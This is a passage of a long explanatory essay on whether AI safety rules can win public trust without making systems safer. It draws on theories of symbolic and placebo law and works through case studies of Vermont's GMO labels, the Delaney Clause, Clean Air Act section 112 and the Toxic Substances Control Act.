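# Can AI safety rules earn public trust without making systems safer?

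## How a rule can change trust without changing risk

AI safety rules are the laws, technical standards and certificates that governments and private bodies use to try to limit the harm AI does. They are meant to make AI systems safer and to give the public grounds for relying on them. Either can happen without the other. People outside a company may not notice when an engineer removes a dangerous fault, and a government can calm the public about a product without making it any safer.

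Empty reassurance matters because people act on their beliefs about a danger. Someone who feels protected may take less care and may stop asking for better protection.

Medicine bottles are the classic example of a safety rule making people less careful. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, while the trend in painkiller ingestions shifted upward. He argued that parents had become less careful. In his account, some left the caps off because they were hard to open, some left bottles within reach because they thought them childproof, and the carelessness spread to medicines without such caps. In a later federal study, however, the Consumer Product Safety Commission credited the packaging with a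 45% fall in yearly child deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). The studies looked at different drugs and different outcomes, so both may be right. The lulling effect needs to be measured case by case, and a rule can save lives even if it makes some people less careful.

Experiments also suggest that people demand less regulation when companies restrain themselves. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies voluntarily limit their own pollution. Fairly modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in an industry had joined. These were private programs, not laws, but the effect reached even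 activists and officials, who presumably know the subject better than most voters.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In research on people and machines, trust usually means a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does when the outcome is uncertain, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines it this way. Trust is a state of the user, so it can differ from the system's trustworthiness, which is how safe or reliable the system actually is. A chatbot that gets one drug dose in ten wrong is equally untrustworthy whether or not its users trust it.

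Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, and miscalibrated when it is too high or too low. People who trust AI too little forgo uses that would have helped them. People who trust it too much, according to *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), may accept inaccurate outputs, give it unsuitable tasks or disclose sensitive information without thinking. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* concludes from the history of earlier technologies that public confidence has rarely matched actual safety well.

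Busuioc and Maggetti complain in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* that writing on AI policy is full of advice on raising citizens' trust, often with no regard to whether the systems deserve it. According to the summary in *Conditional Values* (2026), their 2026 work rejects maximum trust as an unqualified goal and calls for calibrated trust based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

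Political scientists and lawyers have given three main explanations for why a weak rule would raise people's confidence. They disagree about when this happens and whether to welcome it.

### Edelman on symbolic reassurance

In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, the American political scientist Murray Edelman (1973) wrote that decades of research had shown antitrust laws and public utility commissions typically gave consumers very little protection, and that the commissions tended to become captives of the companies they supervised. Yet politicians still won votes by supporting them. This was his plainest statement of a puzzle he had taken up in a 1960 article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence*. He had developed the wider theory in a book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964).

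Edelman answered that the laws had a psychological effect. If private gas and electricity companies could raise their rates whenever they pleased, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people object, because the approval reassures them even if the bill is no smaller.

A rule can change trust without changing risk only when its effects are ambiguous and many people are anxious about the problem. Consumers can rarely tell which price ceilings protect them and which exploit them, so those who fear big business are eager to believe that a well-publicized agency does what its founders said it would. People in a poor neighborhood who want a traffic light, by contrast, can see whether they got one. Edelman made the same point about civil rights laws. They reassured affluent liberals, whose own rights were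 fairly secure, but a Black person whom the police had arrested on false charges and then beaten found no ambiguity or comfort in them. New pollution laws also brought a sense of victory, though it was usually far from clear that they came with the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters.

Legal scholars call such statutes symbolic legislation, meaning law that promises protection but delivers little because of how it is drafted or administered. John Dwyer's work on US chemical laws is the best-known treatment. Edelman did not mean the term as an accusation of bad faith, though it sounds like one. He thought officials like to be reassured themselves, and that the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them.

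AI meets both of Edelman's conditions fairly well. Few users could judge whether an audit had made a system safer, and surveys show public anxiety about AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites data in which fewer than half of respondents worldwide trust AI systems and most worry about AI's broader impact.

One weakness of the theory is that, while Edelman could cite research on how regulation affected prices, he inferred the reassurance mainly from the absence of protest. People may stay quiet because they feel safe or because they have given up. Even a very visible and expensive policy can fail to reassure people. Evans (2025), in *Punishment as Placebo*, cites work by Andrea Corradi and Eric Baumer that found that higher levels of imprisonment in the United States did not leave individuals less afraid of crime.

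### What people learn from a law

The expressive theory of law, which the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams did much to develop, covers a wider class of effects. An expressive effect is a change in beliefs or norms caused by a law's message rather than its penalties. McAdams identified two ways this can happen, and Nadler (2017) explains both with everyday examples in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*. The first is coordination. A "No Smoking" sign makes it easier for nonsmokers to confront smokers, and smokers who expect this may decide not to light up even when no inspector is near. The second is information. People learn from a new seatbelt law what legislators collectively know about the risk of driving without a belt, and what their fellow citizens think of those who do.

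A seatbelt law of this kind makes people more worried, whereas Edelman's regulatory laws made them less worried, probably because different people have to obey them. Users infer that an activity is dangerous when they have to follow the rule themselves, but may infer that somebody has taken care of the danger when the manufacturer has to follow it. AI rules mostly apply to the companies that build or deploy the systems, so they are more likely to reassure people than to worry them, though a much-publicized law could also alert people to a hazard they had never thought about.

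Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, doubted that law has much power of this sort. He argued that people mostly do what they want or think right unless some outside force stops them, and that most of law's influence comes from coercion. Nadler considers his idea of coercion too broad, since it includes even the wish to keep one's neighbors' good opinion. But she also thinks McAdams's picture is too simple, because people look to their own group and not to society at large. Seatbelt use in Turkey, where it is compulsory, was predicted by people's belief that those who mattered to them approved of it, but not by their belief that belts save lives.

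Group loyalty can even reverse the effect. Most American proposals to tax sugary drinks for health reasons failed because people resented government meddling. Philadelphia passed its tax in 2016 after the mayor avoided mentioning obesity and talked about paying for preschool, and the council extended the tax to diet drinks, which do not cause the diseases in question. Gun sales in the United States have jumped after mass shootings because buyers feared new restrictions. People also fight over some laws purely for the statement they make. Nadler (2024) writes in *Expressive law and social norms* that both sides in the dispute over sodomy laws understood that such laws were unlikely to change anyone's sexual behavior.

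A national average can hide the effect of an AI rule on public trust. A statute might raise confidence among people who trust the legislature and lower it among people who do not, and a survey that reported only the average could show no change.

### Aviram's placebo effect

Law professor Amitai Aviram uses the term "placebo effect of law" for a law's effect on perceived risk, apart from its effect on actual risk. Aviram's main article on it appeared in 2006, but *In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (Aviram, 2005) had already applied the theory to corporate fraud. Unlike Edelman, who saw something potentially antidemocratic, Aviram saw a benefit at least some of the time.

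Investors respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ from the actual risk. Suppose any given US company has a 5% chance of committing a fraud that destroys much of its shareholders' investment, and no enforcement can lower that chance. Some investors will sensibly stay away. But if investors believe the chance is 50%, far more of them will stay away than the actual risk warrants, which hurts them and everyone else.

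Aviram explains why people tend to overestimate well-publicized risks. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability bias, so a few notorious scandals make the problem seem widespread. They also become alarmed when they see that other people are.

Frightened voters more readily believe a politician who says a new law has dealt with the problem than one who says they are imagining it. "People don't know that they misestimated the risk, so they credit the law," Aviram told the University of Illinois News Bureau, in *Legal expert says laws often follow when public's fears exceed reality*. When the fear is of fraud, perceived risk drops toward the true figure, investors come back, and society is better off even though fraud is as common as before. Aviram's favorite case is airport screening after the attacks of September 11,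 2001. Many travelers had switched from planes to cars, which are more dangerous, as the economist Richard Langlois pointed out in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (2009), a discussion of Aviram's work. If screening got them flying again, it made them safer even if it never stopped a hijacker.

Aviram limited the claim to cases where the public already overestimates the risk. If minority shareholders correctly expect a 10% chance of mistreatment, and a new law cuts it to 9% but they believe it has fallen to 5%, they will invest too much and take on more risk than they agreed to. Air bags may have a similar effect, because drivers already underestimate the chance of a crash and talk of safer cars might make them more reckless. A law can also frighten people who had not been worried, just as finding one piece of glass in the yard makes someone walking barefoot wonder how much more there is.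 Aviram's claim also requires that the reassuring measure not crowd out a better one.

Aviram thought the shareholder case unlikely because politicians gain little by legislating about dangers that do not already alarm voters. That reasoning is plausible for the day a law passes.

The case for reassuring the public is less plausible ten years later, when the law is still in force but the panic has faded. By then the public's estimate of the risk may be about right or too low, in which case the same reassurance does harm. Langlois worried instead that, nearly eight years after the attacks, airport screening might be reminding passengers of terrorism and raising their fears.

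Aviram was also confident that compliance programs, the internal systems companies use to police their own staff, do not stand in the way of stronger measures, because governments remain free to act. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that this freedom is not enough. Their subjects were also free to demand stricter rules, but modest measures made them less inclined to do so.

One of Aviram's own examples also suggests that the better a placebo reassures the public, the less pressure there is to adopt a measure that works. An imaginary company, Acme, gains $5 from misconduct. An effective compliance program costs $3 and ends the misconduct, while a sham costs $1 and does not stop it. A court cannot tell the two apart, so it cuts the fine for misconduct from $10 to $5 if Acme has either one. Some customers can tell, and their boycott costs Acme another $3 if it runs the sham.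 Acme would therefore lose $4 with the sham and $3 with the effective program, so it chooses the effective program. But if the sham convinces enough customers to bring the cost of the boycott below $2, it becomes the cheaper choice.

Evans objects on ethical grounds, taking the medical comparison literally. A doctor who prescribes a placebo has to answer for any harm it does, for deceiving the patient and for charging for something inert, and Evans asks the same questions about mass imprisonment. Aviram's welfare calculation leaves out the wrong of deceiving people. The objection is strongest when officials know that a rule is weak, and it has less force when they believe in the rule themselves, as Edelman supposed.

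The most awkward problem for AI may be that nobody knows how often next year's systems will fail dangerously. Aviram's examples come with a known rate of fraud or a long record of flights. Without a comparable figure for AI, an official cannot know whether public fear is exaggerated, and therefore whether calming it would help.

### The trust gap

Whether reassurance does good depends on whether the public already trusted AI systems too much or too little. The trust gap is the public's estimate of how often systems are safe, minus how often they are. A positive gap means overtrust, and a negative gap means undertrust. Many people use the phrase more loosely to mean a lack of public confidence, as in the title of *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, although the paper also calls for confidence to rest on evidence the public can inspect. In the looser sense, any rise in trust counts as progress, even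 if the systems are no safer.

In this example, 700 of 1,000 AI systems are safe before a weak new rule, and 720 are safe after it. The rule also raises the public's estimate of the share that are safe by 25 percentage points. The table compares two publics that differ only in how much they trusted AI before the rule.

| | Mildly distrustful public | Very distrustful public |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are safe | 70% → 72% | 70% → 72% |
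| Public's estimate | 60% → 85% | 40% → 65% |
| Trust gap, in points | −10 → +13 | −30 → −7 |

The mildly distrustful public ends up further from the truth than it began, and it now errs on the dangerous side, believing that 850 systems are safe when 720 are. The very distrustful public ends up much closer to the truth, although the rule and its small gain in safety are the same. Because belief rises by 25 points and safety by 2, the gap (belief minus safety) rises by 23 points wherever it starts. Calibration therefore improves only if the gap began below −11.5 points (−23/2).

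The measure is crude. It counts systems without considering how much harm each could do, so 13 points of overtrust is more serious in medical software than in a music recommender. It is also an average, so a public that correctly believed 72% of systems were safe would have a gap of zero but might still rely on the wrong ones. Whether a certificate helps people identify the safe systems is a separate question of conditional probability, and the history of website privacy seals provides some evidence on it.

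Working out a trust gap requires measuring both trust and risk, and most of the research above measures only one. Viscusi had figures for poisonings and inferred that parents had grown careless. Edelman had studies of prices and inferred that voters felt reassured. Malhotra and colleagues measured the demand for regulation, but not pollution. Evaluating any rule therefore means finding out whether trust changed, as shown by surveys, purchases or the demand for further protection, and whether risk changed, as shown by accidents, violations or tests that the regulated company does not control.

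## Vermont's label for genetically engineered food

On July 1, 2016, Vermont began to require labels on genetically engineered food, which is made from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory (genetically modified organisms, or GMOs). No other US state has put such a law into force. Manufacturers had to label any product with more than 0.9% engineered ingredients by weight or face a fine of $1,000 a day (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*). The label was a plain statement such as "partially produced using genetic engineering".

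Vermont's law required a label but did not ban any ingredient, set a safety limit or order any tests. That makes it the closest thing to a clean test of whether a rule can change trust without changing risk. The test was short because a federal law overrode Vermont's within a month, although the labels stayed on packages for much longer.

### Alarm or control

Many scientists and economists expected the label to frighten people. The American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed mandatory labels, and the usual argument was that shoppers would see a label as a warning. Lusk, in *GMO labels*, recalls firmly believing this and says that Cass Sunstein argued the same. On this view, people would infer from the label, as they do from a seatbelt law, that legislators must know of some danger.

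Others expected the label to calm people. People tend to see a risk as smaller when they feel they have some control over it, and the label lets shoppers avoid engineered food. It might also build trust in the companies, which would no longer seem to be hiding something.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether GMO labels change how people judge or choose food. Kim, Kim and Arora ran four experiments in *GMO Labeling Policy and Consumer Choice* and found that "contains GMO" labels cut the market share of engineered foods more than "non-GMO" labels did. The 181 respondents in *Food Labeling and Consumer Associations with Health, Safety, and Environment* (2021) rated foods labeled GMO as less healthy and less safe than foods with other labels. But Lusk and Marco Costanigro had found little evidence in their survey experiments that a label raised or lowered people's aversion, and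 in *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students with negative attitudes toward GMOs chose the same foods with or without the labels. Unlike these studies, Vermont's case involved a legal requirement covering a whole state's groceries.

### The five surveys

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined 7,871 responses from two surveys, including 2,755 from Vermont. Jane Kolodinsky, an economist at the University of Vermont, had been polling Vermonters by telephone about engineered food since before the labels appeared. Lusk, then at Purdue University, had been running a monthly online survey of the whole country. Three survey waves came before the labels and two after.

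Kolodinsky and Lusk used a difference-in-difference design, which subtracts the change in the rest of the country from the change in Vermont, so that a national shift in attitudes would not be mistaken for an effect of the label. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most hostile, Vermont's average fell from 3.854 before the labels to 3.617 after them, a drop of 0.237. The average in the rest of the country rose by 0.044. The estimated effect of the label is therefore a drop of 0.281, assuming that Vermont's average would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the average elsewhere.

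The estimate was almost the same, −0.264, after Kolodinsky and Lusk adjusted for age, education, income, party and other characteristics, and −0.262 after they added a national time trend. It more than doubled, to −0.594, when they let Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. It was −0.579 when they left out five nearby states, where people might have seen Vermont's labels. All the estimates were statistically significant, and none supported the prediction that labels would alarm people.

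The two surveys used different questions, however. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed "the use of GMOs in the food supply". People in the national sample said how concerned they were that genetically modified food they ate over the next two weeks would pose a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk point out that subtracting one change from another removes any constant difference between the questions. It does not remove a difference in how events affect the answers to each question. A Vermonter who objected mainly to companies keeping quiet about their ingredients could oppose the food less once the labels appeared, without thinking it any safer.

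### The 19% figure

Kolodinsky and Lusk reported that the labels reduced opposition by 19%, and the press repeated the number. They divided the estimate with separate trends (0.594) by the model's figure for Vermont after the labels (3.077). A percentage reduction normally uses the starting level or, in this case, the level the model predicted without labels (3.671), which gives 16%. Dividing the raw difference of 0.281 by Vermont's actual average before the labels gives about 7%.

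The figure of 3.077 is also the sum of four coefficients in the model, not an average of anyone's answers. It is far below the 3.617 that Vermonters actually averaged because it leaves out the adjustments for demographics and trends. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* nevertheless gave 3.077 as the average resident's score after the law.

Comparing the effect with how widely Vermonters' answers varied is more informative than expressing it as a percentage of the score. The raw estimate is about a quarter of a standard deviation and the largest estimate about half of one, so the shift was modest or moderate. The 19% figure does not mean much because the scale has no natural zero. If the pollsters had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the same calculation would have given 29%. The figure also does not mean that a fifth of opponents changed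 their minds.

### A possible return from a peak

The averages for each wave raise a bigger doubt than the arithmetic does.

| Survey wave | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of US (concern) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.741 | 3.188 | 0.553 |
| March 2015 | 3.775 | 3.335 | 0.440 |
| March 2016 | 4.012 | 3.162 | 0.850 |
| *Labels required, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.474 | 3.360 | 0.114 |
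| March 2017 | 3.715 | 3.188 | 0.527 |

Opposition in Vermont jumped in March 2016, dropped sharply by November and by March 2017 had returned to almost exactly its 2014 level. The difference between Vermont and the rest of the country followed the same pattern. The first and last surveys alone would suggest no change, while comparing March 2015 with March 2017 would show that Vermont had become slightly more opposed relative to other states. Without the March 2016 survey, the raw estimate shrinks from −0.28 to about −0.15.

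The table also shows why separate trends doubled the estimate. Vermont's opposition score was rising before the labels and rose again after them, so the model fitted an upward trend and measured the drop against the level that trend predicted. But the rise between November and March could equally be the reassurance wearing off.

In March 2016, a bill for voluntary national labeling failed in the US Senate, which removed one of the last threats to Vermont's law, and Kellogg's, General Mills and other large companies announced that they would label their products nationwide. Kolodinsky and Lusk thought that campaigning could not explain their result, because Vermont's legislature passed the law without a ballot measure, so nobody had campaigned to sway voters. Adalja and colleagues interviewed leaders of Vermont Right to Know, the coalition behind the law, who gave a different account. The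 coalition had run a series of local campaigns after the law passed, and in 2015 the state ran more of its own while it drafted the detailed rules. If these campaigns increased opposition to genetically engineered food, that opposition may have fallen again once the campaigners had won.

Only Vermont had the law, so anything else that changed attitudes there between March and November 2016 would look like an effect of the label, even with a sample of thousands.

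### Was it the label?

Kolodinsky and Lusk say they cannot identify why opposition fell, though they mention a sense of control and greater trust as possibilities. In their study, Vermonters were no more likely to report seeking or seeing information about genetic engineering after the labels appeared than before, which weakens any explanation that depends on people reading labels. Perhaps many did not notice the labels, or did not count a line of small print as information.

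The closest thing to a replication suggests that the politics may have mattered as well as the label. *Do Labels Make A Difference* (Pazuniak, 2018), a master's thesis that Kolodinsky supervised, compared Vermont with Oregon and Colorado, where voters had rejected compulsory labels in November 2014. Opposition fell most in Vermont but also fell a little in the other two states, which got no label. Pazuniak concluded that even the idea of transparency eases opposition. However, the fall in Oregon and Colorado was too small to distinguish from chance in that comparison, and the thesis reused much of the same survey data, so it is not independent confirmation. It does offer some support for a real change in Vermont. Pazuniak also pooled the three states and compared them with the rest of the country, using a Vermont baseline from 2013 and 2014, before the peak. Support for engineered food still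 grew more in the three states than elsewhere.

Sales data show no sign that the label either alarmed or reassured shoppers. Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereal sales at more than 10,000 grocery stores. They compared Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont" built from Maine counties whose buying patterns had matched Vermont's. They found no detectable change after July 2016 in the share of sales going to engineered cereals or to cereals certified as non-GMO. The big cereal companies had also put the labels on boxes in Maine, which weakens the comparison, but sales within Vermont did not change detectably either. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a shift of a few percentage points. Pazuniak compared a wider range of groceries in Vermont and Oregon and also found no short-term change in prices or quantities sold.

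The debate over the law did change purchases. After the bill passed Vermont's lower house in May 2013, the market share of certified non-GMO cereals rose about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in its synthetic twin. *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (2023), the published version of the study, attributes 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products to differences in consumer awareness tied to legislative activity, including in states that never adopted a label. The alarm that some predicted may therefore have come from the debate rather than the label. Aviram's warning that a law can frighten people who had not been worried seems to apply to the years before this law took effect.

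People can become less hostile to a food and still buy the same amount of it. Popular Science noted in *Labeling GMOs might not actually make them seem scarier* that the surveys contained no data on what people ate, and that Vermont may not be representative of other states because it was unusual in passing such a law. People who cared most about avoiding engineered ingredients could also already look for a non-GMO seal, so the label gave them little new information.

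### The federal label

The law that overrode Vermont's created the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which became compulsory in January 2022. It might have been a much larger test than Vermont's, but its disclosures are easier to miss. The required word is "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO" or "genetically engineered". Companies may use text, a symbol, a code to scan with a phone or an invitation to send a text message. Highly refined ingredients such as corn syrup are exempt if no modified genetic material is detectable in them.

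Kolodinsky and other colleagues found that between 2018 and 2021, as companies phased in the new disclosures, consumers reported seeing non-GM labels more often than GM ones. In the University of Vermont's *Research on Genetically Modified Food Labels Published*, Kolodinsky suggests that scannable codes are part of the reason, since shoppers have to know to look for the code and then scan every package in the cart. If few people see a disclosure, it can't alarm or reassure many people.

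Begley (2026) reports in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* that a federal appeals court ruled against parts of the rule in October 2025. The court held that the rule's scannable codes and text messages did not give consumers meaningful access to the information, and that an ingredient does not stop being engineered because a test cannot detect it. Begley and Schultz (2026) report in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* that a lower court has now ordered those provisions to lapse on that date. The existing rule stands until then. If the replacement puts visible words or symbols on many more packages, researchers will be better able to test whether Vermont's result holds elsewhere.

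Early national polling gives little reason to expect that passing a law is enough to earn public trust. The Extension Foundation's *Navigating the Grocery Store Aisle* notes that 39% of Americans in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey said genetically modified foods were worse for health. By 2018, when the federal law had passed and many national brands already carried labels, the figure was 49%.

### Why reassurance may have helped

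Those figures also show that the public feared engineered food far more than the evidence justified. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that engineered foods on the market were less healthy or less safe than others. Much of the public therefore had too little trust that the food was safe to eat, and the trust gap was negative. If the label made Vermonters less fearful, it brought their beliefs closer to the truth even though it didn't change the food. Aviram thought a placebo effect of law does good in cases like this.

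The argument assumes that opposition is fear, which is only partly right. The Vermont poll did not ask whether engineered food was safe. People also object to it because of the weedkillers farmers use on resistant crops, or because they dislike the companies that sell the seed, and evidence that the food is safe to eat does not refute those objections. Lusk adds that Vermonters became less opposed, but their average response stayed on the opposed side of the scale.

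The label also gave no information about safety, so its content could not have caused any improvement in calibration. In the Purdue release, Lusk guessed that shoppers saw the disclosure on brands they already trusted and decided that if the ingredient was good enough for the company, it was good enough for them. Shoppers could reason the same way about a harmful ingredient.

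## US laws that promised to remove chemical risks

Unlike Vermont's label, three federal laws passed between 1958 and 1976 made promises about safety. Congress promised to keep cancer-causing additives out of food, to protect the public from hazardous air pollutants with a margin of safety, and to control dangerous industrial chemicals. Regulators and courts have argued over the results ever since, which makes it possible to see where each promise failed. There is much less evidence about what the public believed, and most of it comes from two recent polls.

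### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new food additive was safe before they sold it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. A 1960 law extended the rule to dyes. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains that the rule applies even when only animals have developed cancer and the risk to people is low or nonexistent.

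The promise was narrower than it sounded, because the legal definition of an additive leaves out ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe, and the clause does not apply to carcinogens that occur naturally in food. The free-market think tank NCPA, which opposed the clause, points out that a cup of coffee contains more carcinogens than the potentially carcinogenic pesticide residues an average person eats in a year. This compares amounts, not potency, but it shows how much of the diet the clause did not cover.

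Saccharin was the hardest political test of the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener after Canadian researchers found bladder tumors in rats that had eaten large amounts. No other artificial sweetener was on the US market at the time, and dieters and diabetics protested. Within the year Congress barred the FDA from going ahead and required a warning label instead, and it repeatedly extended that arrangement. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumors arose in a way that does not apply to people, and in 2000 Congress dropped the label requirement too. The outcome was probably sensible, but Congress had made an exception to an absolute rule once it threatened a familiar product that voters wanted to keep.

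Regulators also tried to make an exception for tiny risks, with limited success. In 1984 a federal appeals court let the FDA approve a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The FDA then approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals. It estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges accepted that these risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA because Congress had left no room for an exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a court applied the same reasoning to four pesticides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed in processed food.

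These rulings made the clause stricter without making food much safer. The clause applied to pesticides only where residues became concentrated in processed food, so the same chemical could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in tomato paste. It could also block a new pesticide while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use.

Congress took pesticides out of the Delaney clause in 1996. Residues in raw and processed food now have to meet a single standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Goldstein and Carruth (2003) note in *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States* that the law also added a tenfold safety factor for children. NCPA adds that the EPA may relax the standard when a pesticide helps to maintain the food supply. The new standard is a weaker promise than the Delaney clause because it tolerates very small cancer risks,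 but it probably protects people better because it covers fresh food and illnesses other than cancer.

The clause still governs dyes, and Red No. 3 shows how slowly a supposedly automatic ban can work. The FDA banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because it had caused tumors in male rats, but still allowed it in food and medicines. Advocacy groups petitioned for a wider ban in 2022. In January 2025, the agency announced that it was revoking permission for those remaining uses "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). Food companies have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies have an extra year.

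According to AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025), the FDA's position was that the science does not support claims that the dye poses a cancer risk to people. Peter Lurie, whose Center for Science in the Public Interest was behind the petition, replied that officials "want to reassure the public" after failing for years to ban the dye. The clause either led to a ban that removed no risk, if the FDA is right, or failed to stop Americans from eating a carcinogen for 35 years after the agency had grounds to act, if Lurie is right.

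### Section 112 and the missing pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 left common pollutants such as soot and ozone largely to state plans. Section 112 gave the EPA direct control over a smaller group that Congress considered more dangerous. Under the procedure Graham describes in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, the EPA first listed a pollutant as hazardous, meaning roughly that it could contribute to deaths or to serious, lasting illness. It then had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to finalize them. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the text did not mention cost. Citizens could sue if the agency missed a deadline.

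In the twenty years before Congress rewrote the section, the EPA listed eight substances and set limits for seven.

| Pollutant | Listed | First final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, beryllium and mercury | 1971 | 1973 |
| Vinyl chloride | 1975 | 1976 |
| Benzene | 1977 | 1984 |
| Radionuclides | 1979 | 1985 |
| Inorganic arsenic | 1980 | 1986 |
| Coke oven emissions | 1984 | None by 1990 |

The EPA met the timetable of about a year only for vinyl chloride. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had to get a court order before the agency would finish the limits on asbestos, beryllium and mercury. By the mid-1980s the EPA was studying 37 priority pollutants, and estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

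The law professor John Dwyer offered an explanation in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). Giovinazzo's *Defending Overstatement* quotes the paper extensively and argues against it. Dwyer was more interested in how an impossible law affects the agency that has to carry it out than in voters, whom Edelman had studied.

The EPA's working assumption was that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so an ample margin of safety, read literally, meant zero emissions. That would have closed whole industries, and no administrator was likely to believe that Congress wanted it. But the EPA had to set a limit only after it had listed a pollutant, and it could decide for itself whether to list one. Officials could therefore avoid writing an intolerable rule by continuing to study the chemical. Meanwhile, legislators got credit for voting for health and against "trading lives for dollars",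 while leaving others to decide how much risk to accept to limit the cost to industry.

A stricter law can therefore give less protection. Suppose 189 air pollutants all do equal harm. Eliminating seven of them removes less than 4% of the harm, whereas cutting emissions of every one by a tenth removes 10%. Real pollutants are not equally harmful, and the EPA may have begun with some of the worst, but those would have to be far more harmful than the rest for eliminating them to prevent as much harm as the smaller cut to all 189.

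Dwyer also complained that symbolic laws lead regulators to make the real decisions out of public view, and the early rules support this. The EPA could not identify a safe level of asbestos. It considered a ban but rejected it, partly because of the economic consequences, and instead limited visible emissions and regulated working methods. For vinyl chloride, it required the best available technology. When the Environmental Defense Fund sued, the agency apparently agreed to adopt zero emissions as a goal. It proposed tighter rules in 1977 but never adopted them. Anyone who relied on the wording of the statute would have believed that these limits protected health with a margin of safety, when they were closer to what industry could manage.

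The wording of the statute can't explain the whole delay. Scientific uncertainty and industry lawsuits also slowed regulation, and some of the people in charge had little wish to regulate. Under Anne Gorsuch, who ran the EPA for President Reagan from 1981 to 1983, the agency listed nothing and proposed nothing under section 112. But the Carter administration, which environmental groups had expected to be an ally, did not issue any final limits in four years either. Graham concluded that reasonably well-intentioned officials were responding to a badly designed law. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* likewise observes that the Act encouraged caution in listing, because the agency had to regulate whatever it listed.

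A federal appeals court eased the problem in 1987, when the section was 17 years old. It held that the EPA had to decide what was safe without considering cost, but that "safe" did not have to mean risk-free. The agency could then consider cost when it added the margin of safety.

### The switch to technology standards

In 1990 Congress stopped waiting for the EPA to list pollutants and wrote 189 of them into the law. A company that wants a chemical removed from the list must show that the chemical is not hazardous. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) describes the new approach, in which the EPA sets limits for each type of plant based on what the cleanest plants already achieve. In an industry with 100 existing plants, the average of the cleanest 12 sets the minimum standard for all of them. The EPA must later check whether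 the remaining health risk is too high.

The agency could now base its rules on measurements from working factories without first finding a safe dose of benzene. But Goldstein and Carruth feared that rules written without regard to risk would lock in existing equipment, discourage research and distract regulators from the most damaging chemicals. They also expected health benefits to become harder to demonstrate. Lower emissions are good evidence that a rule has changed what factories do, but they do not show how many illnesses it has prevented.

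Goldstein and Carruth attribute the change partly to public anger. A 1986 law had required factories to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and people could look up the figures for their own community. Industry put up relatively little opposition because it expected tougher rules regardless of the actual harm. Edelman thought reassurance depends on ambiguity, but the release figures removed much of that ambiguity, and the public did not stay quiet.

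Technology standards are not permanent either. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists a rollback of limits on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen that companies use to sterilize medical equipment.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 failed for nearly the opposite reason. Congress directed the EPA to weigh health against cost and act against "unreasonable" risks, rather than to eliminate all risk. It then made it very hard for the agency to prove that a risk was unreasonable.

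About 62,000 chemicals already on the market stayed there without a safety review. To order a company to test one of them, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was difficult without test results. To restrict a chemical, the agency needed substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk and had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection.

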